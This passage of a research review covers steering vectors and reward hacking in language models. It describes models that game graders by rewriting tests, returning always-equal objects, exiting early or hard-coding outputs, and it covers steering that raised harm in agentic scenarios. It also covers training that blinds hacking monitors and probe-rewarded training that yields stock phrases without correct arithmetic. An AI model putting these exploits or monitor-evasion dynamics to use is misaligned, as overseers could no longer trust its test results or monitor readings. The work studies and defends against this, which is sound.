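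On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, cheating changed in the opposite direction. The researchers had accidentally left each project's later history available, including the correct repair. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports that Qwen tried to look this up in 15 out of 100 attempts when steered towards a script, 6 when steered towards a person, and 11 without steering. These differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

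If both results hold up, expecting a human reader may make the model more likely to break rules when it can justify doing so openly, and less likely when it would tend not to disclose it. Testing this would require counting how often Qwen disclosed its rule-breaking on each benchmark.

Khursheed and colleagues also found that these measures of hacking can give conflicting results. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. The trained models hacked less than the original on School of Reward Hacks, but about as often on the ImpossibleBench tasks built from real software projects. After reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking, the models learned to hack on coding tasks but still hacked less than the original on School of Reward Hacks. A vector that reduces hacking on one benchmark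 may therefore leave it unchanged or increase it on another.

Steering Qwen towards believing that its grader was a person or a script did not make it more capable. On 33 problems from a February 2026 mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students (HMMT), with four attempts at each, steering in either direction slightly lowered accuracy. With strong steering towards a person, the model more often ignored the required answer format or chatted about the problem without committing to an answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, success rates did not differ significantly between the two directions, although Qwen took more turns per attempt when steered towards a script. Steering also changed gaming, sycophancy and harm, but these pass rates do not show those changes.

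### Separating who grades from what they grade

The prompt pairs differ in more than the grader's identity. The script checks whether an answer matches the correct one, while the person rates how good it is. A reader who replied to the post separated these two differences by writing four versions of the grading statement for each of 48 tasks:

| | Marks the answer correct or incorrect | Rates overall quality |
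|---|---|---|
| Machine grader | MC | MQ |
| Human grader | HC | HQ |

With each label standing for the mean activation under that statement, the two contrasts are

evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The evaluator and criterion directions sum to MC − HQ, which closely matches the original vector (cosine 0.863). The original vector had a cosine of 0.661 with the evaluator direction and 0.757 with the criterion direction, so it contained a good deal of both. Because the two directions overlap, the commenter removed each one's overlap with the other and steered with what remained.

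The table shows results for negative steering, then positive. The reward-hacking gap appears to be the score under the stated rule minus the score for general quality, so a larger gap means more reward hacking. For the two harmful scenarios, the table uses the smaller dose, because at ±0.3 even the random vector changed the rates by up to 46 points.

| Vector | Reward-hacking gap (−0.3 / +0.3) | TruthfulQA accuracy (−0.3 / +0.3) | Murder (−0.1 / +0.1) | Leaking documents (−0.1 / +0.1) |
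|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 5 / 32 | 88.1% / 79.6% | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% |
| Machine versus human | 8 / 30 | 87.6% / 83.2% | 72% / 72% | 72% / 72% |
| Correctness versus quality | 11 / 16 | 86.3% / 82.5% | 56% / 78% | 50% / 92% |
| Random | 17 / 14 | 85.3% / 85.7% | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% |

For gaming, the machine-versus-human part changed the gap by 22 points, nearly as much as the full vector (27), while the correctness-versus-quality part changed it by 5. In this model, the idea of a machine grader apparently encourages gaming more than the idea of strict marking does. This might be unexpected, since a strict marking rule seems the better reason to tailor answers to it.

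The other results less clearly support the commenter's conclusion that harm in the agentic scenarios depends on the criterion, while gaming, truthfulness and personality depend on the evaluator. At ±0.3, the two parts changed TruthfulQA accuracy by similar amounts, 4.4 and 3.8 points. The random vector changed the rate of leaking documents by 16 points, as much as the full vector did, but in the opposite direction. In the commenter's personality tests, the full vector left Machiavellianism at its unsteered level of 34 on a 100-point scale, although the original post had reported an increase. Power-seeking rose from 19 to 33.

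Steering with equal doses may exaggerate how much each part contributes, because each part has a cosine of only about 0.45 with the full vector. The same caveat applies to the mood and task components of task badness.

The original vector had almost no overlap with a direction for seeking loopholes (cosine 0.005) or one for acting ruthlessly (0.018), but steering along it still increased gaming and harm. As the theory predicts, the angle between two vectors is a poor predictor of whether they have similar effects. Checking a success direction only for overlap with a known hacking direction could therefore miss a component that leads to hacking.

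### What the vector might be changing

The vector could represent the difference between machines and people in general, rather than between graders. The commenter built another direction from statements that a program or a person would archive the answer without judging it, and its cosine with the original vector was 0.535. Steering with this direction would show whether grading matters at all, but the commenter did not report that test. One of the forum researchers doubts that the difference between machines and people explains everything, because in preliminary experiments a contrast between two machine graders, an AI reward model and a grading script, also affected some of the behaviors.

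The experiments need controls that use meaningful but irrelevant contrasts as well as random vectors, because such contrasts may have larger effects than random vectors. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* is a forum post about a training method that uses vectors to keep hacking out of the deployed model. In its tests, a vector for vampires versus werewolves eliminated hacking as effectively as the relevant vectors did, while the hacking rate stayed at 9.4% with a random vector. The vampire-werewolf vector guided training instead of steering a running model, but the result is still a reason to test irrelevant contrasts here.

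As a check, the forum researchers built a vector from the same tasks with a statement that a human would grade them and with no statement about grading. Steering away from the human grader along this vector did not increase harm in the agentic scenarios, so the harm seems to come from pushing towards automated grading, not just from removing the idea of a human grader. Results in the text adventures were mixed.

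*RL creates split personas*, an earlier post, proposes that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. The researchers use this hypothesis to interpret their results: the idea of a script would bring out a persona suited to exploiting tests. Alternatively, steering may only change what the model expects the grader to reward. The researchers think this explanation is too narrow, because no ordinary test script would reward letting someone die.

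A third possibility, raised in a comment, is that automated grading suggests a game with no real stakes. This fits one of the text adventures, where Qwen shot a vampire on the grounds that shooting is often the safest choice in such games. Prompts that mention a script but also describe real consequences for people could help separate this explanation from the others. The evidence so far comes from one model, mostly with one vector at one layer, and even the direction of the effect depends on the benchmark. It shows that statements about grading can produce a vector that affects gaming, but not that other models respond the same way.

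### Changing the belief by training instead of steering

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed beliefs about the grader without steering. They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages that described what graders reward. In one copy, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while another authority preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured

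grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. It should be near zero if the model ignores both.

The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns what a grader prefers may infer that users want the same thing. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also requires an intervention to change only what the model believes the grader wants. The vector from the forum post fails this requirement because it also changes who the model thinks the grader is, and perhaps how high the stakes seem.

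Højmark and colleagues applied their test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. In a test where the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise, its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one. This is better evidence than the steering study provides that such beliefs can affect a capable model's behavior, but it does not show that a single direction represents them.

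### Style that pleases human and model judges

Reward models, which score answers in place of a human judge during training, provide good evidence of which styles graders prefer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard ranking.

Confident tone had a large effect on the reward models' choices. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident version. A success direction computed from scores like these would probably include a confident tone.

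An older reward model gave higher scores to wordy answers to grade-school mathematics problems, but several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes rating a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that attempts to train out the preference for length went too far. Steering along a success direction could therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on the grader.

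Formatting can also influence reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes the number of paragraphs among the features they exploit. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for such biases with pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, and the other is at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. These pairs could also show whether a success direction tracks quality or style.

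Fein and colleagues also computed difference-in-means directions for several biases and removed them from the reward models' activations. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases with little loss of overall accuracy, but it did not work for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the agreement direction reduced this but introduced other errors, such as less agreement with users who were right. If agreement and quality overlap in the same way in a steered model, an experimenter could not simply subtract sycophancy from the model's success direction.

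*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model is corrected for one style bias, training against it shifts pressure to other style features that still correlate with its scores. It also gathers evidence that the human judgements used to train reward models favour long and sycophantic answers.

### Sycophancy vectors and judges can disagree

Researchers can build a sycophancy vector by contrasting a model's activations when it is told to please the user with its activations when it is told to be honest. In a student experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, steering with such a vector raised a model judge's sycophancy rating from 4 to 90 out of 100, while the text stayed coherent. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents used a sycophancy vector to steer a model into producing non-sycophantic answers, then trained the model on them.

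The student then trained the model on multiple-choice questions in which the user always suggested a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty that increased with a judge's rating of how much the response deferred to the user. In two training runs, this rating fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points on new questions, but the projection onto the sycophancy vector rose by 0.29 and 0.22. When the reward depended only on correctness, the projection hardly changed.

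The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the model had learned to hide its sycophancy. In the run where the student checked, the projection rose by about the same amount when the original model read the trained model's answers, so the change was in the text and not in how the trained model processed it. The rise was only about a tenth of the projection's usual spread. The judge and the vector seem to measure somewhat different things, and either measurement could be wrong for these answers.

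In a further run, the student added the projection to the penalty. The projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's rating of how deferential the model appeared did not change significantly.

### When a success direction would contain a belief about the grader

The experiments with grader vectors and invented documents deliberately created beliefs about the grader. In a success direction taken from ordinary passes and failures, anything in the prompt about grading cancels out if every attempt has the same prompt and grader.

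Mixing tasks with different graders can bring the grader into the vector, just as mixing easy and hard tasks brings in difficulty. Suppose a script grades half the tasks and the model passes 80% of them, while humans grade the other half and the model passes 40%. Script-graded tasks then make up 67% of the passes and 25% of the failures, so the representation of a script grader enters the vector with a weight of 0.42, the difference between those two shares.

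The belief could also enter the difference between passes and failures when all the attempts are at the same task, if the model does better on some of them because it thinks about the grader. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint noticed this and answered 4. If that grader supplied the outcome labels, attempts that followed the grader would pass and those that followed the user would fail. The difference between them would probably contain both the belief about the grader and a tendency to act on it.

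The value axis also provides indirect evidence. After researchers trained a model to recognise an evaluator, the axis gave higher readings on prompts that mentioned that evaluator. But the training deliberately created this association. To test whether ordinary success directions encode the model's beliefs about its grader, researchers could compute a success direction from tasks with a single type of grader, remove the part it shares with a grader vector, and compare its effects on gaming and real correctness before and after the removal.

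## Studies of directions fitted to labelled cheating

If cheating has its own direction inside a model, researchers could check whether a success direction contains it and, if so, remove it. In 2026 several groups looked for such a hacking direction by contrasting labelled examples of cheating with other work. Steering against the directions they found greatly reduced cheating, in some cases with little loss of ability. But the contents of a hacking direction depend on what the cheating is compared with, and a direction fitted to known cheats can miss others.

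### Hacking compared with declining to hack

To find a hacking direction, Meek and colleagues used the 103 runs in which Qwen3.5-27B could pass the garbled tests only by hacking. The runs lasted up to 120 turns and took about three hours on average. Another language model labelled each sentence-length segment. Hacking segments plan or carry out a hack, while decline segments reject one, typically by accepting that the tests will fail. The hacking labels matched human labels fairly well (an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is perfect). The researchers fitted the direction on 24 of the runs that ended in a hack.

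For each kind of segment, they subtracted the average activation over the rest of the same run, then averaged the results over runs. They scaled the two vectors to length 1 and subtracted again:

u ∝ v_hack − v_decline

The vectors for hacking and refusing to hack had a cosine of +0.35, even though the two behaviours are opposites. Meek and colleagues suggest that the vectors overlap because both kinds of segment occur when the model is deciding how to finish the task, usually just before it acts. To test this, they took turns with no hacking or refusing and contrasted the reasoning shortly before an action with earlier reasoning. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.63 with the part that the two vectors share.

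At a cosine of 0.35, that shared part makes up (1 + 0.35)/2, or 67.5%, of each unit vector's squared length. A direction that contrasted hacking only with the rest of the run would therefore consist mostly of what hacking and declining have in common. Subtracting v_decline removes this part. However, u still has a cosine of −0.24 with the direction for being about to act, because decline segments more often lead straight to a submission. Steering away from hacking therefore also pushes the model toward submitting what it has.

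The researchers used the J-lens, a vocabulary readout, to list the words that each end of u makes more likely. The hacking end favours "trick", "disguised", "cunning" and "manipulated", and the other end favours Chinese words for "confirm", "corroborate" and "correct". The shared part favours "anyway" and "hopefully", but also "fake" and "workaround", perhaps because a model that rejects a workaround still has to think about it.

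Every pass in these runs is a hack, so u contrasts cheating with honest failure, not with honest success as the word "correct" suggests. A success direction computed from the same runs would probably resemble u, so using it to steer a model towards success would push the model towards "trick".

### Adding, capping and flooring

Meek and colleagues steered in three ways. With v for a direction of length 1 and p for the projection of the activation h onto it, the formulas are

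add: h′ = h + a·v

cap: h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)·v

floor: h′ = h + max(0, τ − p)·v

Adding moves every activation by the same amount, a. A cap only lowers projections above the threshold τ, and a floor only raises those below it. Suppose three tokens have projections of −5, 1 and 6 along the hacking direction. Adding with a = −6 gives −11, −5 and 0, while a cap at 0 gives −5, 0 and 0. Both bring the highest projection down to 0, but the cap leaves the first token unchanged and lowers the second by only 1.

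A cap suits this direction because the projection tends to spike before a hack. Its peak over a stretch of reasoning predicted hacking better than its average did. A cap also changes fewer activations, so it is less likely to push the model into a state that its later layers handle badly. This advantage shrinks as the cap is lowered, because more tokens are affected.

The table shows some of the results on 30 tasks, with two attempts at the impossible version of each and two at the original, solvable version. The optimised vector was trained directly to make refusals more likely and hacking sentences less likely. The rules are written principles against reward hacking.

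| Intervention | Hacks (impossible version) | Honest submissions (impossible version) | Solved (original version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap u at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap u at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap u at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Add u, a = −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Add optimised vector, a = 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Floor on a direction for citing the rules, τ = 10 | 20% | 62% | 78% |
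| Rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The model stopped nearly all of its cheating and still solved about as many ordinary problems, so the activations that produce the two must be at least partly separate. Each figure is based on 60 attempts, so the differences in the last column could be chance, and capping has no clear advantage over adding. The full table also lacks results for a random vector of the same size, which earlier experiments showed can sometimes reduce cheating too. Putting the rules in the prompt worked about as well as steering, but most of that benefit disappeared when the user told the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing.

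The direction also had effects outside coding. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks with exploitable grading rules, adding u with a = −24 cut hacking from 42% to 28% without damaging the text. Meek and colleagues then had the model write stories in which telling the truth would cost the main character something. Across six scenarios, the character lied in an average of 33% of stories without steering, 56% with the strongest steering towards hacking and 27% with the strongest steering away from it. The direction therefore seems to include something broader than gaming tests, such as willingness to deceive.

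### A monitor prepared before the model cheats

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used programming problems that have honest solutions, so the same model could produce both honest passes and hacks. A program could exploit the grader by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or altering the test report. The instructions described all three exploits and forbade them. GPT-OSS-20B almost never used them at first, but often did after further reinforcement learning in this environment.

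The researchers wanted a monitor they could build before the cheating appeared. They had another language model write examples of using an exploit, considering and rejecting one, or never considering one, and recorded the original GPT-OSS-20B's activations on these texts. Using an approach they call representational effective theory, they then trained a small network to compress the history of activations at each token into 128 numbers that help predict the next token's 128 numbers. They also trained the first number to indicate whether the text was hacking.

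On 553 responses from the later model, the monitor flagged all 278 that contained a hack and 14 of the other 275. Ten of those 14 included reasoning about an exploit. The examples of rejected exploits train the monitor to distinguish using an exploit from reasoning about one.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered the model by nudging the activation towards a lower hacking score whenever the score exceeded 0.5. On 64 problems, with one response to each, detected hacking fell from 24 responses to none, a drop too large to be luck. All twelve responses that had passed the tests without a detected hack still passed. Two more also passed, which could easily be luck, but more responses ended without an answer. Pushing the score up increased hacking.

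A linear probe switched on by the same kind of rule did equally well at this dose, so the result doesn't depend on the more elaborate method. At higher doses, the elaborate method kept more honest passes than the probe did. When steered along a difference in means, the model often gave no code answer.

"No detected hacking" means that the three known exploits no longer appeared. A separate check by another language model found that some steered responses still contained hard-coded answers. One program, written at a higher dose, ignored its input, counted how many times the tests had called it and returned the expected outputs in order. It passed the tests, and the main evaluation had no rule to catch it.

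### Hacking that rebounds during training

The share of passes that are hacks can change quickly during training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody told them to.

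In the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own code usually failed the new checks. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and soon did this most of the time. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

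Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and its hacking never rebounded, though Llama's still did.

In the first phase, test rewriting is probably more common among failures than among passes, but after the rebound nearly all passes involve it. Computing a success direction with the same method at two checkpoints of the same model, a few dozen training steps apart, could therefore produce vectors with opposite effects on cheating.

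To detect the hacking, Wu and Tang built a shortcut direction from 60 pairs of contrasting sentences, none of which contained code. In one pair, the first sentence is about closing support tickets without fixing the problem, because the metric counts closures, and the second is about fixing the problem properly. Projections onto this direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The sentences discuss metrics and evaluators, so they are closer to the task than the lack of code might suggest, but the direction still transferred well.

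They then used the shortcut direction to penalise hacks during training. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. In the version that worked best, attempts with a positive z received

new reward = reward × (1 − λ·σ(z))

where σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other attempts kept their reward. At λ = 1, a successful hack with z = 1 keeps about 0.9 of its 3.5 points, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. At λ = 2, its reward becomes −1.6. That probably explains why Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time at λ = 1 but only 24.9% at λ = 2.

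The table compares this penalty with other methods. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model could edit the test function. They measured how many problems it solved when it couldn't edit the function, so rewriting the tests could not raise that figure.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini hacks | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama-3.2-3B hacks | Llama-3.2-3B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open to changes, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
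| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut penalty, λ = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests closed to changes | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The shortcut penalty recovered most of the lost problem-solving ability but left a good deal of hacking. This may be partly because it compares attempts within a group, so if every attempt hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward. The published method takes the shortcut score from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every attempt at a problem, so z would always be zero. Presumably Wu and Tang took the score from the attempts instead.

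### Penalties that blind the monitor

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used their monitor in training, and the results depended heavily on how they applied the penalty. When the monitor only lowered the reward of flagged attempts, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without the penalty. A linear probe did about as well. A penalty based on the difference in means made the reward collapse, and the researchers stopped that run early.

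They also added the monitor's score directly to the training objective, so that each update could adjust the weights specifically to lower the score. By step 720, the monitor's original alarm no longer went off when they showed the trained model known hacks.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports similar damage to a probe. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hacks and on other attempts) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 within 150 updates when training could adjust the model's weights through the probe's score. It stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with other kinds of penalty. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97 or more in every case, so the model still represented hacking, but in a form the old probe couldn't detect. A success direction could therefore appear unrelated to hacking when compared with a hacking direction computed before such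 training, even if it is related.

### Where hacking directions are imprecise

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, also built a cheating direction from ImpossibleBench and subtracted it from a coding model's activations. Cheating fell from 7.8% of 103 tasks to 3.8% with steering only while the model read the prompt, and to 1.0% with steering throughout. But legitimate solutions also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6% and 13.5% respectively. Steering therefore prevented four to seven cheats but lost about ten legitimate solutions.

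This is much worse than the trade-off Meek and colleagues found. Suppressing cheating in the thesis required steering several layers at once, which may have disturbed the model more. The thesis's cheating direction may also have overlapped with the activations needed to solve problems.

A model can score high along a hacking direction without going on to hack. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen on different mixtures of benign and reward-hacking examples. They placed the models in a text-based household game with extra actions, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. The version trained only on hacking examples had the highest average hacking score, 0.97 out of 1, but took an exploitative action in 1.9% of steps. A version trained on an even mixture scored 0.89 and took such an action in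 45.0% of steps.

The monitor had learned to distinguish a model trained on hacking from one trained on benign data, so it may measure how much a model resembles the hacking-trained one more than whether it is about to cheat. Steering against a hacking direction reduced exploitation in some of the mixed versions, but not reliably. Directions built without hacking examples can also be imprecise. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that one such direction, task badness, did not separate hacks from honest failures in GPT-OSS.

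### Overlap between success and hacking directions

The most direct test would be to build a success direction from runs in which a known share of the passes are hacks, then measure its overlap with a hacking direction. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest measurement comes from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which studied eight reward models. Each model scores an answer by taking the dot product of the answer's final activation with a fixed vector, w. Moving the activation along w raises the score, so w is a kind of success direction. *HARVE* compared good answers with altered versions of about the same length that contained a flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The difference between the two gave a hacking direction.

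The cosine between w and the hacking direction averaged −0.05 over the eight models, ranging from −0.28 to +0.12. The average rose to +0.24 when the researchers used only pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer. This second figure had to be positive, because the flawed answer scores higher in each of those pairs, so the average difference between the answers must point partly along w. That difference shows which features fool these reward models, but not how much their scores depend on such features. Flawed legal answers are also very different from rewritten tests.

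As with the grader vectors, overlap between directions predicted their effects poorly. The hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction for long, elaborate writing. But removing this style direction from w didn't help the models prefer good answers on the kinds of flaw it targeted (a change of −0.8 percentage points), while removing the full hacking directions improved this by 16.7 points.

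The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on a model like the one Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied, which produces honest passes, hacks and failures on the same kind of task. With q again for the share of hacks among the passes, the success direction can be written as

v = (μ_honest − μ₋) + q·k

where k = μ_hack − μ_honest is the difference between hacks and honest passes. An experimenter could vary q from 0 to 1 by choosing which passes to include, steer with each vector, and count hacks and honest solutions. If hacking rose with q while honest solutions did not, the pass marks would be turning cheating in the data into cheating under steering.

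### Screening a success direction

Screening a success direction starts with finding the hacks among the passes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) proposes counting a program as a confirmed hack if it contains a known exploit, passes the ordinary grader and fails a stricter one. The rule requires both the exploit and the failure because the exploit code may never run or the solution may be correct anyway, and the stricter grader may reject a program for an unrelated reason.

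Once the hacks have labels, the simplest repair is to drop them and recompute v from the honest passes. If too few honest passes remain, the experimenter could instead remove the part of v that lies along k:

v′ = v − (v·k / ‖k‖²)·k

This also removes any part of honest success that lies along k, and the thesis suggests that this loss could be large. A gentler option would be to steer along v while capping the projection onto k, which would limit how far steering can push the model towards hacking. The studies described here did not test that combination. Any of these repairs would need testing on tasks where the model can cheat.

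Hacks without labels would escape all three. Suppose that 10% of the passes are labelled hacks with direction k₁, and another 10% are unrecognised hacks with direction k₂, perpendicular both to k₁ and to the honest part of v. Then

v = (μ_honest − μ₋) + 0.1k₁ + 0.1k₂

Removing k₁ leaves 0.1k₂ untouched. The repaired vector would have no overlap with the known hacking direction and would look clean.

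The program that counted its calls is one real example of such a hack. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes another, in which an agent downloaded the original version of a test file from a public website and copied details from it into its own work. Copied work can be correct, contain no exploit and pass the stricter grader, so the rule above would count it as honest. The paper also describes unearned passes that weren't clearly cheating, such as answers containing facts that weren't in the documents the agent had retrieved. Labelling these as hacks would add ordinary errors to the hacking direction.

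A direction built from general descriptions of gaming, like Wu and Tang's, might catch some kinds of cheating that nobody has labelled. So far they have tested theirs only on models that rewrite their tests.

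## Training experiments that reward a correctness direction

Training a model to score well along a success direction may be unsafe even after researchers remove the known hacks from the direction, because training can reinforce behaviour that was rare when they fitted it. One small student project read a correctness direction, steered along it and then used it as a training reward, which allows a comparison of the three uses.

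### A probe for correct arithmetic

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters. The model had to solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 97, 11 and 46 can be combined to reach 62 as 97 − 46 + 11. A program called the verifier gives 1 point for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on this score, the model solved 53.5% of a small test set, up from 28.6%.

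Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained a linear probe to predict correctness from the activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before it gives its answer. On 406 new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.980, compared with 0.904 before reinforcement learning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 0.974. By this point the model has written out its search, so the probe may only need to detect whether the search ended with a working equation.

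The signal seems to reflect whether a particular answer is correct, not just how easy the problem is. The model often gave several answers in one response, and in 490 responses the first was right and the last wrong. A similar probe, read at the start of each answer, gave the first an average 86% chance of being correct and the last 15%.

Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. *HSRM* (2026) and *CLUE* (2025) also use a model's activations to judge finished answers, without rewarding the model for the score.

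Steering along the probe's weights did not help. Compared with steering along a random vector, it changed accuracy by −7.2, +2.1 and −3.1 points at three increasing doses. But the steering began only after the model had finished reasoning, when it had little left to do except state an equation. Even the smallest dose was half the activation's usual length, while Kumaran and colleagues had nearly eliminated abstention with a dose of 6%. With 97 starting points, the test could also have missed an effect of 10 points. The result gives no reason to expect steering to help, but it doesn't rule out an effect from smaller doses or earlier steering.

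### Rewarding the probe's score

Yeung and Ramaswamy next replaced the verifier's score with the probe's estimate of whether the answer was correct. Run A started from the model already trained on the verifier's score, and run B started from the model before that training.

| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
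| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the probe's score rose to 0.99 while the verifier's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The verifier's score is reported as accuracy, but it seems to include the 0.1 points given for readable wrong answers, so true accuracy was probably lower. In a separate test after training, the first answer was correct in 23.6% of responses from run A and 7.3% from run B.

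To find out what the model had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step", "therefore" and "verified". Of the responses from the model trained on the verifier's score, 15% contained at least three kinds, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.32. After run B, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One of these responses gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, when the target was 25.

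The drop in correlation is partly automatic, because a phrase that appears in nearly every response can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The increase in the share of wrong answers with at least three kinds of phrase, from 12.5% to 100%, is more informative. The probe had probably learned to associate this style with correctness, and training then produced the style without the correct arithmetic. Inserting the phrases into otherwise unchanged responses would test that association directly, but the project doesn't report that experiment.

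The two models also failed in different ways, though both reached a probe score of 0.99. The model in run A gave many answers per response, while the model in run B usually gave one.

### Whether the direction became causal

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering test on the final model from run A. The table shows accuracy before and after training on the probe's score.

| Dose | Before: probe direction | Before: random | After: probe direction | After: random |
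|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | – | 23.7% | – |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

After training, accuracy at a dose of 1.0 was 8.3 percentage points higher with the probe direction than with the random one. According to the project, training had made a previously inert direction partly causal.

Most of that gap comes from the random vector, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points from the unsteered level. The probe direction raised it by only 1.6 points. At the highest dose, the probe direction did worse than the random vector.

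The sample is also too small. With about 97 starting points, 0.083 amounts to eight answers, and its standard error is about 0.06. The reported percentages suggest two answers per starting point, which could reduce the error to 0.04 at best. The project calls the result significant because it lies outside a "null band" of −0.07 to +0.02, but that band is only the range of the three differences measured before training. The direction became causal only if the effect grew during training. At a dose of 1.0 it grew from 0.021 to 0.083, but this increase of 0.062 has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.09, so it could easily be chance.

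A control used another direction associated with correctness, fitted at words such as "verified" within the reasoning. It was nearly perpendicular to the rewarded direction (cosine 0.038), and its effect at the same dose was −0.015 relative to a random vector. This control is suitable for testing whether training affected only the rewarded direction, but the difference between the two directions' effects is again less than two standard errors. The same unsteered model scored 23.7% in one test and 27.8% in the other, which shows how much these figures vary.

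Reliably detecting a gap of 0.08 would take roughly 400 independent starting points per condition, and detecting growth from 0.02 to 0.08 would take well over 1,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that ordinary standard errors are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a 36-item test whose ranking changed when it was expanded to 500 items.

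Rewarding a correctness direction during training is a plausible idea. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Before the models began hacking consistently, they learned to predict what the tests would accept, and removing the related directions from their activations reduced hacking. But *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can rotate a probe's direction, so the same vector may represent something different after training.

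### Designs that limit the probe's influence

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two designs in which the verifier still supplied a reward. The first multiplied the two scores:

reward = verifier score × probe score

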